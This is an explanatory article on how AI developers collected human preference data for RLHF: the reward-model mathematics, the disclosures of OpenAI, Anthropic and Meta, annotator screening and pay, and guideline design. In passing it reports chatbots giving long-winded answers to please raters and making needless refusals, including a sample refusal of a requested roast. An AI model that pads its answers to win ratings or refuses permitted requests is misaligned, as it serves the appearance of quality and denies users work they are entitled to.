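# Unpublished Know-How in Collecting Human Preference Data for Chat Models

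## Preference data and what the labs disclosed about it

Preference data is a record of people's choices between answers written by a language model. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models on these choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so that the models learn to write the kind of answer people pick. A person who makes these choices, usually for pay, is called an annotator ("labeler" in OpenAI's papers), and one choice between two answers is called a comparison.

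Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published the mathematics of RLHF in enough detail for others to implement it. OpenAI in particular disclosed less and less about how it collected preference data: who the annotators were, what instructions they followed, which requests they saw, how their judgments were checked, and how collection continued as the model improved. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much that knowledge was worth, because they cannot tell from a finished model which of its qualities came from its data.

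### From one comparison to a trained model

Take a user who asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The model produces two answers:

- Answer A: "About six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the cold tap."
- Answer B: "Eggs differ in size and starting temperature, so there is no single correct cooking time."

An annotator reads two answers to a prompt, A and B, and picks A. The dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The entry doesn't record the reason for the choice, and A may be incorrect even though the annotator preferred it to B. An annotator told to favor caution might well have picked B. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) suggests that InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, hedged on simple questions partly because OpenAI had told annotators to reward humility.

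Training calls for a verdict on far more answers than people can read; the last stage for InstructGPT ran through 256,000 of them. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the annotators. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The scores of two answers give a predicted probability that a person will prefer one of them:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

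Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 1.8 and B at 0.6. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 77% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 1/1.30 ≈ 0.77. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.26 if the annotator chose A and 1.46 if the annotator chose B. Each training step reduces the loss by moving the two scores apart if the annotator chose A, or together if the annotator chose B. The push on each score is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected option, which is 0.23 if the annotator chose A and 0.77 if the annotator chose B.

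*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss at OpenAI two years before InstructGPT. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same 77%. To fix the zero point, both OpenAI teams shifted the scores so that human-written texts averaged zero. At Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested the predicted probabilities against fresh comparisons. They matched closely for a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, while a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

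The reward model sits in the middle of a three-step pipeline, which InstructGPT made standard.

1. Annotators write answers themselves. These are demonstrations, and the language model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. Annotators rank answers that the model has written, and the reward model learns from the rankings. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so one prompt could yield anything from 6 to 36 comparisons.
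3. The language model answers prompts with no annotator involved, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores.

In the third step OpenAI subtracted a penalty, β·log(π_new/π_old), from the reward model's score. Here π_new is the probability of the answer under the model being trained, π_old is its probability under the model from the first step, and β is a small constant. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for other kinds. For the same reason, a team that wants to train the model further has to collect comparisons on the newer model's answers and repeat the second and third steps.

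Some setups did not need demonstrations. Bai and colleagues started from a model that already behaved as if it had been given a helpful prompt, and went straight to comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) places preference training today between imitation of written answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Comparisons remain useful where no program can check the answer, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

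### Published, private and tacit know-how

OpenAI found early that the algorithm alone was not enough. In a 2019 project, annotators gave high marks to summaries that the researchers themselves thought fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues sent annotators large batches of comparisons between rounds of training and stayed in close touch with them through detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Their summaries were much better, but they had also moved to larger models and changed parts of the algorithm, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to how they worked with annotators. They still thought this work important enough to document at length.

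The knowledge a team needs for this work comes in three forms. The first is published detail that a competent engineer can work from, such as the loss function, the learning rates and the size of the KL penalty (β was 0.02 for InstructGPT).

Some of this know-how is in documents that companies keep private, though a lab could quickly publish them. The main ones are the guidelines that define a better answer and the contracts with the vendors that recruit and manage annotators. Lambert describes the guidelines as "intricate documents with extensive details, corner cases, and priorities", and notes that default contract terms often forbid the buyer to release the data.

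The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people and teams have but that written descriptions do not fully convey. Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators a list of six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, but told them that there were no firm rules for trading one off against another and that this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". The researchers themselves agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion evidently conveyed something that the instructions did not, although some of that agreement may have been deference to a colleague. Bai and colleagues relied on a similar skill when they judged annotators by reading their conversations, which they found easy to do by intuition. Their paper describes this method, but a reader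 would still have to develop the skill to use it.

The system card (a safety document) in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists "tacit knowledge transfer between scientists" among the factors that can speed up AI development internationally. The remark is about AI research in general and does not mention annotation.

### The record from 2020 to 2023

The earliest account of how researchers worked with annotators is also the most thorough, and it concerns summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons with their paper. In the appendix, they explain that they did many comparisons themselves, hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. They also describe where they hired annotators, how they paid them and when they dismissed them. They break the comparisons down by which two model versions wrote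 the summaries, and admit, "We didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from" (a policy is a version of the model).

With InstructGPT, in March 2022, OpenAI moved from a research task to a product, and most of the prompts for comparisons now came from its customers. Ouyang and colleagues still described the collection in detail. They reported a team of about 40 contractors, the criteria of a screening test, screenshots of the interface, and the mix of requests, of which 45.6% asked the model to generate text and 12.4% were open questions. They also published the labeling instructions for the final evaluations, but the annotators who produced the training data had followed a different order of priorities. OpenAI did not release the comparisons. The paper gives little information about repeated collection, except that most comparisons came from models trained on demonstrations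 and some from later ones.

Anthropic's paper followed in April 2022 and went further on the data. Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness comparisons and hoped that such releases would become "a standard practice". They gave counts for three successive rounds:

- 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons on an initial model;
- 52,000 and 2,000 on a version that picked the best of several answers;
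- 22,000, all on helpfulness, on models that they retrained roughly every week for about five weeks.

Bai and colleagues had less to disclose about guidelines because they mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. As a result, annotators and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summarization work. Annotators still preferred the finished model's answers to those of hired professional writers slightly more than half the time. This is some evidence that a lab could train a good chat model without elaborate guidelines, but the evidence is limited because the judges came from the pool that had supplied the training data, and Bai and colleagues themselves thought many of the writers' prompts were too easy.

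The accounts became short with the announcement of ChatGPT on 30 November, which covered the method in two paragraphs (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. For the comparisons, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, chose one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. The announcement doesn't include the number of trainers, their guidelines or any checks on their work. OpenAI partly attributed the model's long-windedness to trainers, who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". Readers therefore had few details about data collection, the part of the method that OpenAI said had changed. The underlying model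 was also newer, so nobody outside OpenAI could separate the effect of the new data from that of the new model.

In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI said it was withholding details of architecture, hardware, computing power, "dataset construction" and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to copy the result quickly. He said safety would become a reason for secrecy as models grew more capable.

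For preference data, the competitive reason for withholding details seems stronger than the safety reason. OpenAI states in the same report that RLHF makes its models "significantly safer", so knowing more about how to collect the data would presumably help other developers build safer models too. There is still a safety argument for withholding it, because RLHF also makes models more useful and easier to sell, and OpenAI worried in the system card about racing between developers. OpenAI did not say which parts of the withheld material the safety reason covered.

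The report covers this work in only a few sentences, although OpenAI had built a department for it. Annotators wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, as before. A footnote describes their working conditions, including a market wage and the right to refuse unpleasant tasks. It also mentions separate guidelines for sensitive and ordinary material but reproduces neither. OpenAI attributes some of the model's unsafe answers and needless refusals to annotator instructions that were not specific enough. The credits may be more informative. Of the 23 core contributors to reinforcement learning and alignment, nine have titles that concern human data or data collection, including a human data lead, two product managers, an operations manager and a "data flywheel lead".

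The Foundation Model Transparency Index (2024), a Stanford scorecard of developers' openness, assessed GPT-4 in its report *OpenAI*. The report gave OpenAI a point for one of six indicators on human labor, labor protections. OpenAI scored zero on the other five, which covered the stages at which people worked, their employer, their location, their wages and their instructions.

The table compares the five documents on each part of the work.

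| Document | Annotators | Guidelines | Prompts | Checks | Repeated collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Hiring channels, hourly pay, survey of 21 people | Excerpt and scoring rubrics | Public Reddit posts | Shared questions; 77% agreement with researchers | Counts for each pair of model versions |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | About 40 contractors, selection criteria, survey of 19 | Instructions for final evaluations | Sources, counts, lengths and kinds | 72.6% agreement among annotators | Brief remark, no schedule |
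| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Hiring channels; about 20 people supplied most of the data | Few; annotators used their own judgment | Annotators' own messages; helpfulness data released | Spot-checks of writing; about 63% agreement with researchers | Three rounds with counts; roughly weekly updates |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT announcement, November 2022 | "AI trainers" | None | Trainers' conversations, no counts | None | "Several iterations" |
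| OpenAI, GPT-4 report, March 2023 | Working conditions only | None; existence of two sets mentioned | Mostly English, no counts | None | None |

Three years after the GPT-4 report, Lambert still called the collection of good preference data "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline". Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The closest was a series of datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a survey, but it fits Lambert's report that many newcomers to RLHF skip human data and use either a reward model trained by someone else or comparisons made by a language model.

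## Recruiting and screening annotators

A team that collects its own comparisons must first decide whose preferences its model will learn. OpenAI tested candidates before they started work on InstructGPT. Anthropic let people start work and kept the ones who wrote well. A year later, Meta made candidates pass four tests in a row. The published results give little reason to think that the tests made much difference to ordinary comparisons, but they don't rule out an effect on sensitive topics and written answers.

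### Tests and spot-checks

OpenAI found its InstructGPT annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through the vendor Scale AI. Customers' prompts covered far more ground than Reddit summaries and occasionally touched on controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who would notice sensitive material and handle it well. They assessed candidates in four ways:

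1. **Flagging.** The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers for sensitivity, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often the candidate agreed.
2. **Ranking.** The candidate ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality. The researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. **Writing.** The candidate answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
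4. **Self-assessment.** The candidate answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive material about many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing. The self-assessment had no pass mark, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized records. A ranking cutoff much above 75% would hardly have been realistic, since researchers in the earlier summarization project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues don't give the size of the initial pool, so outsiders can't tell how selective the process was.

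The researchers deliberately kept the team to about 40 people so they could communicate closely with annotators who did the work full time. Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree, though none had a doctorate. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this group did not represent the people who would use the model.

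Meta used a longer process with firmer pass marks for Llama 2-Chat, a chat model that anyone could download. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists four tests.

| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions covering sensitive topics, ranking answers and two pieces of writing | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
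| 3 | 31 questions on grading answers and ranking alternatives | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Matching on more than 26 of 31 questions means at least 87% agreement, well above OpenAI's soft cutoff. A threshold this high is reasonable only if most questions have fairly clear answers. Before setting the third test, Meta collected responses from several team members, and these would have shown where the team disagreed.

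A test of this length still misclassifies many people. If the questions are independent and equally hard, a candidate who would agree with the team on 90% of such questions in the long run has about an 81% chance of reaching 27 out of 31, and one who would agree on 80% has about a 23% chance. Adding more tests screens out more weak candidates but also more good ones, and the lab's own staff must answer or grade each test.

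Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They invited US workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The 20 or so most prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data, and the researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They added the ones they liked to a list of "select" workers and to a Slack channel, where the workers could raise problems with pay or with the task. Anthropic banned a small number of others for very poor work.

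Anthropic also hired people on Upwork after similarly light vetting. Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour, which encouraged careful conversations, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. Anthropic had to monitor pay on both platforms, and it raised the rate when workers pointed out that one version of the model took longer to reply.

Bai and colleagues guessed that good writers make good judges, but never tested this. They also did not select workers for agreement with the researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

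### Whether screening mattered

A direct test of screening would be to train one model on comparisons from screened annotators and another on comparisons from unscreened ones, with everything else the same. None of the three labs reported doing this. OpenAI came closest by hiring a second group of annotators from the same vendors without giving them a screening test, but it used none of their judgments for training.

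The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), and the screened annotators 72.6% (±1.5). The difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if screening improved agreement. The two groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built on, at about the same rate.

Ouyang and colleagues ran this experiment to find out whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. It is good evidence on that question but weaker evidence about screening, partly because annotators can agree without judging well. Two people who both pick the longer answer without reading it will agree every time. The unscreened group may also have had easier comparisons, perhaps because more of its pairs came from models of very different quality. A shared preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is also not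 a demanding test. Annotators chose the largest InstructGPT model over the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, and with a gap that wide almost any attentive reader would pick the same winner.

A more basic limitation is that three of OpenAI's four screening criteria concerned sensitive material, but only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content. If unscreened annotators agreed with one another 20 percentage points less often than screened annotators on those prompts, and equally often on the rest, their overall agreement rate would be only 1.4 points lower. An experiment that reports only the overall rate could easily miss the effect that OpenAI designed the screening test to have.

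The experiment also does not cover writing. An annotator who wrote poor demonstrations could do harm that an agreement rate would not show, so the writing tests may have been more useful than the ranking tests.

Both groups came from the same vendors, so the experiment's results may not apply to annotators recruited elsewhere. Upwork and Scale AI attract and retain particular kinds of people, so much of the selection may already have happened. Anthropic also saw signs that the source of annotators matters. Bai and colleagues tried the general and international populations of Mechanical Turk and found the quality "considerably lower", though they relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. They judged quality by reading people's writing, so they may have underrated some competent judges who wrote less fluent English. OpenAI's survey suggests that living outside the United States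 was not a major obstacle in itself.

A second OpenAI result shows that reward models trained on some annotators' preferences predict other annotators' choices nearly as well. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of annotators they had not learned from, against 72.4% for annotators they had. Since random guessing would get 50%, the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance with new annotators. All five groups consisted of OpenAI's regular annotators, so the experiment does not test the effect of screening.

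If preferences carry over this well, whom a lab hires should matter less, at least within one pool, because the reward model mostly learns what annotators have in common. Bai and colleagues found a hint of this at Anthropic. On about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers whose choices it was trained on did. One explanation is that annotators' individual slips and quirks partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, though errors they share do not. A screening test helps with shared errors only if the researchers who set it don't make them too.

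All this suggests that a competitor who hired from similar vendors, but lacked OpenAI's screening test, would have collected nearly as good data on ordinary requests. A bad recruiting channel would have been a greater risk to data quality than the missing test.

### From generalists to specialists

Testing annotators' taste does not make generalists competent to judge a medical diagnosis or a tax plan. OpenAI generally told its annotators to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge, although some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Anthropic did not expect its workers to check facts, and they often preferred answers with broken web links. These gaps were tolerable while models still made obvious mistakes, but became more serious as finding the mistakes increasingly required an expert.

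The vendors' business has changed accordingly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, explains why. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still not reliable enough for much professional work. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. AI companies therefore began paying lawyers, consultants, writers and other professionals to define good work in their own fields in enough detail for a model to train on. They have spent billions of dollars on this work.

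Mercor has grown fastest on this demand. It started in 2023 as a service that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. In August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star.

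Some hourly rates are very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, as its chief executive discussed in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Most advertised rates are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) puts the median at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. The site is a job board that may earn commission on sign-ups.

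Pay also varies a great deal between platforms for what looks like the same work. The figures below are the highest and lowest median hourly rates that any platform advertised in each field. They come from the same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
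| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Wage differences between the countries where platforms hire probably explain part of the spread in pay, but they cannot explain all of it. Among jobs open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance combined, while Volga Partners advertised $24. A lab that asks only for "lawyers" could presumably get very different people from different vendors.

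An advertised rate is also a poor guide to income. Mercor's $4 million a day is about $133 per contractor, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Some contractors work full days and others do almost nothing, but the average suggests that for many the work is a side job or intermittent.

Labs pay experts high prices because they expect the experts' judgments to be worth the money, but the prices don't measure how much experts improve a model. Much of the experts' work is also no longer comparing responses. On one Mercor project, where a single task took hours, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria that an ideal answer should meet.

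Generalists have not disappeared either. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, published on 30 November 2026, the science journalist John Horgan quotes a recruiting email he received from Mercor (Horgan, 2026). According to the email, the company wanted him for a network of "Generalist Expert" contractors who write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning. The work is still broad, but the recruiter chose an author with a long-running column at Scientific American.

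### How annotators describe the work

The Verge and New York Magazine feature follows one recruit through the new hiring process. Katya (a pseudonym) had lost her work in content marketing to AI when she saw an advertisement for copywriting work paying from $45 an hour. Applying led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her résumé over a webcam. Some weeks later the company offered her a place if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

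Katya enjoyed the job and thought the pay was good. Managers called the buyer only "the client" and never explained what the data was for. The project stopped after her second day, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. 凤凰网 reports that this time she judged real conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing their English. Having just lost one project without warning, she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

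This is one person's account, but others describe the same insecurity. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes highly qualified professionals who earn $150 an hour or more and are just as easy to discard. Futurism reports on Wall Street Journal interviews with Mercor contractors, including an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, has the most detailed figures on lower-paid workers. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which represents workers at Google's parent company, released it on 30 September. It draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Respondents reported medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone with the median wage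 and hours who also waited three unpaid hours a week would effectively earn about $13.60 an hour.

Several of the complaints bear directly on the quality of the data:

- 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training.
- Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately.
- Workers also complained that the standards used to evaluate their own work were unclear.

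An annotator who doesn't understand the subject and has too little time to look it up can still choose between two answers, but will probably judge them by features that are quick to see, such as length, tone or tidy formatting. A reward model cannot distinguish these choices from informed ones, so it will learn from both.

OpenAI's 19 survey respondents had been much more positive in 2022. All of them agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and all were glad to have done the job. Nearly 90% thought the pay was fair, though about a third found the work repetitive. The two surveys aren't directly comparable. OpenAI surveyed its own contractors, fewer than half of whom replied, while AWU-CWA and TechEquity campaign for better conditions and included people who rate search results as well as people who judge chatbots. But the results may also differ partly because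 OpenAI's annotators could get answers from the researchers in a shared chat room, while Katya did not know which company she was working for.

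## Writing the guidelines

Even well-chosen annotators need to be told what a lab means by a better answer. The InstructGPT paper includes about a page of OpenAI's guidelines for annotators. That page shows how such rules work, but it would have misled a team that used it to collect training data.

### OpenAI's published rules

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of what they meant.

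A helpful answer does what the user intended, clearly and without rambling. If the user worded a question badly, it answers the question they meant to ask. It also avoids inventing context. For example, a model drafting a polite reply to an email shouldn't make up that the user is busy this time but free next weekend. Inventing details is fine when the task is imaginary, such as writing to Socrates.

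A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary should contain only information from the source. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise. OpenAI specifically ruled out the evasive reply that it isn't clear.

The definition of harm covered physical injury, psychological and social harm, and damage to property, the environment and institutions that people depend on. Bad real-world advice also counted, but sexual or violent content counted only if the user had not asked for it.

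An answer can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so OpenAI also gave rules for trade-offs:

- On most tasks, the more truthful and harmless answer ranks higher.
- The more helpful answer ranks higher if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. All three conditions must hold.
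- If two answers are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the one more likely to harm the end user ranks lower. If the task doesn't make clear which one that is, the annotator marks a tie.
- In borderline cases, the annotator asks which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

A tenant asks for a note telling her landlord that she will withhold rent until he repairs the boiler. Answer A is a firm, well-written note which states that the law entitles all tenants to do this. Answer B is a note that asks for the repair by Friday and leaves out the threat. Below the note is an explanation that withholding rent is legal in some places and can lead to eviction in others.

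A does what she asked, so an annotator could reasonably call it much more helpful. But its legal claim is false in many places, which is more than a slight lapse, and legal advice is on OpenAI's list of high-stakes domains. So the exception doesn't apply, and B ranks higher. If she had only wanted a note asking a neighbor to return a ladder, and A had exaggerated how long he'd had it, all three conditions would have been met and A would have ranked higher.

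Suppose instead that B also contained the threat but justified it with a different legal mistake. Either note could lead to the tenant losing her home, and an annotator who couldn't tell which mistake was more dangerous would mark a tie. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped them when it trained the reward model, so the model learned nothing from these pairs.

The customer-assistant test doesn't settle the original pair, because some people would rather have the note they asked for and others would rather have the warning. OpenAI conceded that such trade-offs could be hard and told annotators to use their best judgment. Annotators also had to use their judgment to decide what "much more" and "slightly less" meant.

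### Helpfulness first in training

OpenAI wrote these rules for the final evaluations of InstructGPT. It told annotators labeling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Under that ranking, they would probably have preferred A, because the tenant asked for a threat and A contains one. An annotator could still have objected that a note that gets her evicted doesn't help her.

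Ouyang and colleagues explain that prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in training would have forced difficult design decisions, particularly about refusals. Different applications carry different risks, so OpenAI wanted to be able to adjust refusals after training. It also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would refuse innocent ones too. OpenAI still evaluated the finished model on truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about".

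OpenAI explained the reversal in the main text and again in an appendix, and the caption under the excerpt mentions final evaluations. OpenAI describes the full instructions the same way in the project's public code repository. But the rules themselves don't indicate that a second version exists, so anyone who copied them without the caption would have trained a reward model on the wrong priorities.

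OpenAI didn't report training a model on each order of the criteria, so it is hard to say how much damage copying the excerpt would have done. The order matters only when the criteria conflict, and in many comparisons one answer is presumably at least as good as the other on all three. InstructGPT also easily beat GPT-3 in evaluations that used different priorities from those it was trained on. A team that copied the excerpt would probably still have ended up with a useful model, but one that was more cautious on delicate requests.

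At least one later team borrowed from OpenAI's public instructions but dropped the order of priorities. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) credits them as a partial source. Lambert was then working on RLHF at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the instructions were presumably for its team, though they carry only Lambert's name. They define the more helpful answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful" and include no separate criteria for truth or harm. They warn annotators about answers that merely announce that the model can do the task, and about answers that drift into an imaginary dialogue between an AI and a human. These warnings probably reflect the faults of the models that the team was comparing in June 2023, so a team with better models would have needed different warnings.

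Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for the vendor's customers, has annotators rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". OpenAI used the same order for training. Taken literally, this order would let a slightly more helpful answer beat a far more accurate one, because Mercor includes no exception like OpenAI's. Mercor also asks annotators to explain each ranking and any trade-off in writing, so a customer could find the cases where the rule gave a bad result. The template isn't evidence of what any particular lab told its annotators.

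### How much to specify

Anthropic largely let its annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because Bai and colleagues were testing training techniques and did not want to prescribe definitions. Minimal guidelines are quick to write, cover subjects nobody thought of in advance, and keep the researchers' own mistakes out of the rules. But a lab that relies on annotators' intuitions can't easily correct one particular behavior, because it has no rule to change. Minimal guidelines probably also contributed to the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators, although disagreement isn't always bad if people want different things.

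DeepMind went much further in the other direction with Sparrow, a research chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided good behavior into 23 rules, such as a ban on threats and a ban on pretending to be human. An annotator took one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and judged whether it had. Annotators also compared responses in the ordinary way, and DeepMind trained the model on both kinds of judgment. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

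Raters can judge whether a chatbot claimed to be human much more easily than whether one answer is better overall. Separate rules also let developers see which rules the model breaks and collect more data on those alone. But the rules help only with the problems they cover, and somebody still has to decide how much a broken rule should count against an otherwise excellent answer.

Meta had to make a similar decision for Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate guidelines and trained a reward model on each. Instructions for building a bomb might be helpful in the narrow sense but unsafe, and with separate guidelines no annotator had to weigh helpfulness against safety. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if the prompt came from the safety data or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

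The main advantage of Meta's method is that engineers can change the balance between helpfulness and safety without collecting the data again. OpenAI's annotators made this trade-off in every ranking, so reversing the priorities would have required new labels. For this flexibility, Meta had to collect a second set of comparisons and train a second reward model.

Separating the criteria does not settle what counts as unsafe. In one of Meta's published demonstrations, a user asks the model to roast him brutally, with swearing. The annotator's sample answer refuses and recommends "positive and constructive feedback" instead. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) uses a similar request to make the opposite point, that a model should generally go along with a user who asks for a roast. The policies differ because the companies wanted different products, not because either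 made a technical mistake. A rival could copy either policy after seeing a few answers.

None of these teams reported training the same model under two sets of guidelines, so the choice between guidelines rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. Published win rates don't help much, because a lab tends to test its model by its own standards. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the content standards in their safety evaluations probably favored Llama 2-Chat. Detailed rules seem most useful when a lab wants responses that annotators wouldn't choose without being told to, such as refusals or corrections of the user's premise. Sensible annotators may not need such rules to judge a recipe or a birthday poem.

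### Corrections during a project

Guidelines usually change once annotators start using them. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs as they answered questions, found inconsistencies and worked out what they wanted to measure. At first, they asked annotators whether each answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped this question because annotators had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text, especially as the prompts came from customers experimenting on a test page. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

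OpenAI also trained new annotators on the project and answered questions in the chat room. A final document may contain the rule that came out of these exchanges, but it usually lacks the cases that made the rule necessary and the interpretations the researchers rejected. Someone with only the document may have to rediscover the same problems.

A final document can contain traces of earlier versions. OpenAI published its complete instructions for a separate evaluation of toxic language, in which annotators rated how plausibly a model continued a sentence. The introduction gives a scale from 0 to 2, but the definition gives one from 1 to 7. A later example treats a score of 2 as plausible, although 2 is near the bottom of the longer scale. OpenAI probably changed the scale without updating every sentence. Its annotators could have asked which scale was right or looked at the rating form, but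 an outsider with only the text would have to guess.

Mercor's *Writing great instructions* advises customers to keep a spreadsheet of questions and rulings. The guide calls it "very tempting" to leave changes in a Slack channel, where new annotators have trouble finding them. It also recommends numbering each version of the instructions and recording which version an annotator used for each task. Otherwise, a reviewer may penalize annotators for following a rule that was correct at the time, and the lab may train on judgments that no longer reflect what it wants.

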